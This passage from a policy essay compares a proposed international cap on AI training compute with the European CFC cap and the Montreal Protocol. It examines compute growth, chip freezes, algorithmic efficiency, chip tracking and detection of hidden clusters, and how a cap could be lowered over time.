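A government would find it hard to repeat the European mistake by accident. If training compute grew fivefold a year, a cap would have to start about 30 billion times above the present level to go 15 years without constraining training.

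Growth that fast can't continue for long, and there are signs of a slowdown. According to Epoch AI, the length of training runs has been growing about 1.4 times a year, but runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. The trend reaches that length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, compute growth of 5 times a year would fall to about 3.6 times.

Money may be a tighter limit. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching 1 trillion dollars a year in 2026. In an article on the leading laboratories, Epoch argues that they can outgrow the rest of the industry for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's chips. After that, growing at the same rate would require spending to more than double each year, which Epoch considers feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the whole economy.

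But growth in AI compute would have to slow severely to recreate the conditions Europe's cap faced. Even at 50 percent growth a year, compute would reach a cap set at twice its current level in 21 months.

Falling aerosol sales made the European cap less restrictive, and something similar could happen to a cap on AI training if companies came to prefer other ways of improving their models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a pause in the growth of training runs to a shortage of chips and to more efficient ways of turning computation into performance. During such a pause, a training cap would seem to leave plenty of room while AI kept improving.

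Fast growth also leaves governments little time to prepare. The Council's 31-month delay in defining production capacity did little harm because CFC output hardly changed. If the largest AI training run grew fivefold each year, it would be 64 times as large after 31 months. Governments would need to have definitions and inspectors in place before a compute cap took effect.

### A freeze on chips

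European CFC makers had plenty of unused production capacity, but AI chips are scarce. Epoch AI's article reports that the price of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026 because supply was tight. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year on average since 2022. If it has grown at a rate of 2.6-fold a year in 2026, it is now near 48 million.

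A freeze on the world's chip production capacity would therefore limit supply immediately and soon affect prices. In this respect, a capacity cap suits AI much better than it suited CFCs.

However, a freeze on chips might do little for some time to prevent the larger training runs its supporters fear. A large training run uses only a small part of a big company's chips. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have supplied about 47 runs the size of Grok 4's in nine months. The company was using them to serve customers and to do research, much of which was experiments rather than final training runs. Even if it could not buy another chip, it could do a far larger run by diverting chips from these uses.

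If the stock of chips were frozen, a laboratory could still rent more of them from others, since the five laboratories with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Chips would become more expensive, and the companies with the most money, which are likely to be those that do the largest training runs, would get more of them. A limit on chips would therefore need a limit on training as well, much as the Montreal Protocol needed limits on both production and consumption.

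A cap on AI compute would also raise some of the same arguments as the European freeze. Announcing a freeze in advance would encourage companies to stock up on chips, and countries with few chips would complain that it fixed each country's present share. Scher and colleagues would let member countries keep buying chips while inspectors monitored their use.

### More capability under the same cap

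A tonne of CFC-12 does about the same harm to ozone whoever makes it and whenever they release it, though the harm depends somewhat on the other gases in the atmosphere. A unit of computation, by contrast, yields more capability as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that these improvements reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year.

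Models trained under a fixed cap would therefore keep improving, as though the cap itself tripled every year. The time until a run at the cap could match a larger run done with earlier methods is

years = ln(size of the larger run / cap) / ln(3)

With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a company could match Grok 4 after

ln(500) / ln(3) ≈ 5.7 years

With a cap of 10^25, it would take 3.6 years. Even the strictest of these caps would only cause a delay unless something else slowed progress in algorithms.

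The factor of three is an average of past progress, and a single invention can exceed it. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the necessary computation by a factor of about seven on its own. If progress sped up to a factor of ten a year, the 5.7-year delay would shrink to 2.7 years. A cap could slow research on algorithms, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, but it would also make better algorithms more valuable.

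The most important difference from CFCs is that scarcity prompts innovation that undermines a compute cap. A shortage of CFCs would have pushed users towards recycling and less harmful substitutes, which would have made a cap work better. When computation becomes scarce, companies look for ways to get the same capability from less of it, even though the cap is meant to limit capability.

Companies can also use more computation when they run a model, by letting it reason at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Since then, the best score on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Reasoning models also need extra training, so not all of the difference comes from longer reasoning.

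Running a model is also getting cheaper. Epoch's research summary reports that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. In the year to November 2026, the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold, while the computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold. Someone who counted only the chips' operations would have missed the remaining factor of about 1.8.

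A cap on training alone would leave out the computation used to run models, which is growing quickly, much as the European cap left out CFC-113. The CFC-113 gap was easy to fix because scientists could weight the chemical by how much ozone it destroyed, but nobody has a reliable weight for converting computation used to run a model into computation used to train it. That weight would differ between models and tasks, and it would change as methods improved.

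Aguirre's draft would limit the rate at which anyone can run a model, and would let an international agency lower the training cap to make up for better algorithms. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself. It would ban some work on general-purpose AI and allow training runs above 10^22 FLOP to use only methods from an approved list. They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to stop, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

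The proposal would be much more intrusive than anything the CFC treaties required. Governments limited the production of a few chemicals and welcomed the search for new ones. The proposal does follow from the arithmetic, though, because a cap on computation that leaves algorithms unrestricted loses its effect within a few years.

### How low a cap can go

A government could offset better algorithms by lowering the cap. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the cap would have to fall by two thirds every year to keep capability constant. By comparison, the original Montreal Protocol would have halved CFC production over about nine years.

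A falling cap becomes steadily harder to enforce. The Commission argued that a few producers are easier to monitor than thousands of users, and this applies quite well to new AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors, only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines needed to print them, and three companies make the special memory they use. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre.

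Chips that people already own are harder to find than the Community's CFC plants, which nobody had to search for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to their owners. They think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

They conclude that satellites can find most data centres with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, because buildings of that size need unusual cooling equipment. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 would fit in a 12-metre container. The evidence for this threshold is thin. It comes from one satellite-imagery project, which found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies can probably do better.

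The level of the cap determines how much this matters. The table shows how long a hidden facility would need to reach each limit if its chips ran at half an H100's top speed.

| Size of facility (H100-equivalents) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 234 days | 6.4 years | 640 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 234 days | 64 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 6.4 years |
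| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 234 days |

(Lower-precision arithmetic could roughly halve these times.)

A company would need close to 100,000 H100-equivalents to break a cap of 10^27 FLOP within nine months, and that many would be difficult to conceal. It could break a cap of 10^24 FLOP in less than eight months with a container of chips. Scher and colleagues therefore set their limit for undeclared clusters at 16 H100-equivalents, which would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, even with lower-precision arithmetic. They expect it would be difficult to find all the clusters above this limit.

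A high compute cap is easy for a government to police but may permit the systems it is meant to prevent. A low cap might stop them, but enforcing it depends on finding computing hardware in small, ordinary-looking buildings.

Small models also make a cap harder to enforce. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best freely available models that could run on a consumer's graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models on several tests. Koopmanschap and Barten leave such cards out of their analysis. A cap on large training runs would probably widen the gap, since developers of small models often learn from large ones, but tracking data-centre chips would not reach models people already have at home.

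### Whether to start with a loose cap

A government that can't get a strict cap might still want a loose one. Companies and countries are more likely to accept a limit that does not restrict what they already do. The agreement would create an inspectorate, a register of chips and a common way of counting, and governments could lower the cap later. If use is growing fivefold a year, the cap would soon restrict it even if governments didn't lower it.

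Arms control offers some support for this. Scher and colleagues describe how the nuclear powers left underground tests out of their 1963 test-ban treaty because those tests were hard to detect. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues suggest reaching their proposed treaty in stages, starting with measures to build trust and share information. These measures would come before any strict cap, but they do not require a loose one.

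The European record is less encouraging. The Community set its cap without a duty to report national figures, then used the cap to resist stricter controls and never tightened it.

The Community could have paired its loose cap with compulsory reporting and a timetable for reductions. But governments can require reports without any cap, as the European Union does for AI models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Monitoring is therefore a good reason to set a reporting threshold, but only a weak reason to add a cap that limits nobody.

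A loose cap may also make later cuts harder. Epoch estimates that the largest data centres take about two years to build, and expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Companies that invest expecting the cap to stay the same will fight any attempt to lower it. The American expert warned of a similar problem with CFCs in 1985.

Delay is also riskier if the danger comes from a particular model. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can predict how large a training run would make a model dangerous, so governments should keep training well below that scale. Once a company has released a model's weights, others can copy them, and a later cap can't undo the release. CFC emissions also couldn't be reversed for decades, but the damage built up gradually and scientists could measure chlorine in the air as it rose. If a single training run could produce a dangerous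 model, there might be no comparable warning. People who think this unlikely will see less reason to accept a strict cap, and the CFC record doesn't show whether they are right.

How governments change the cap probably matters more than the starting figure. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either country could therefore prevent a permanent reduction, just as any member state could in the Council. A compute cap could instead follow the Montreal Protocol's rule for its last cut, so that it fell each year unless both countries agreed to keep it unchanged.

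Such a timetable would have to lower the cap steeply. A cap that began at 10^27 FLOP and fell by two thirds a year would reach 10^24 in a little over six years. By then inspectors would have to find clusters of 100 chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not think is possible with current methods.
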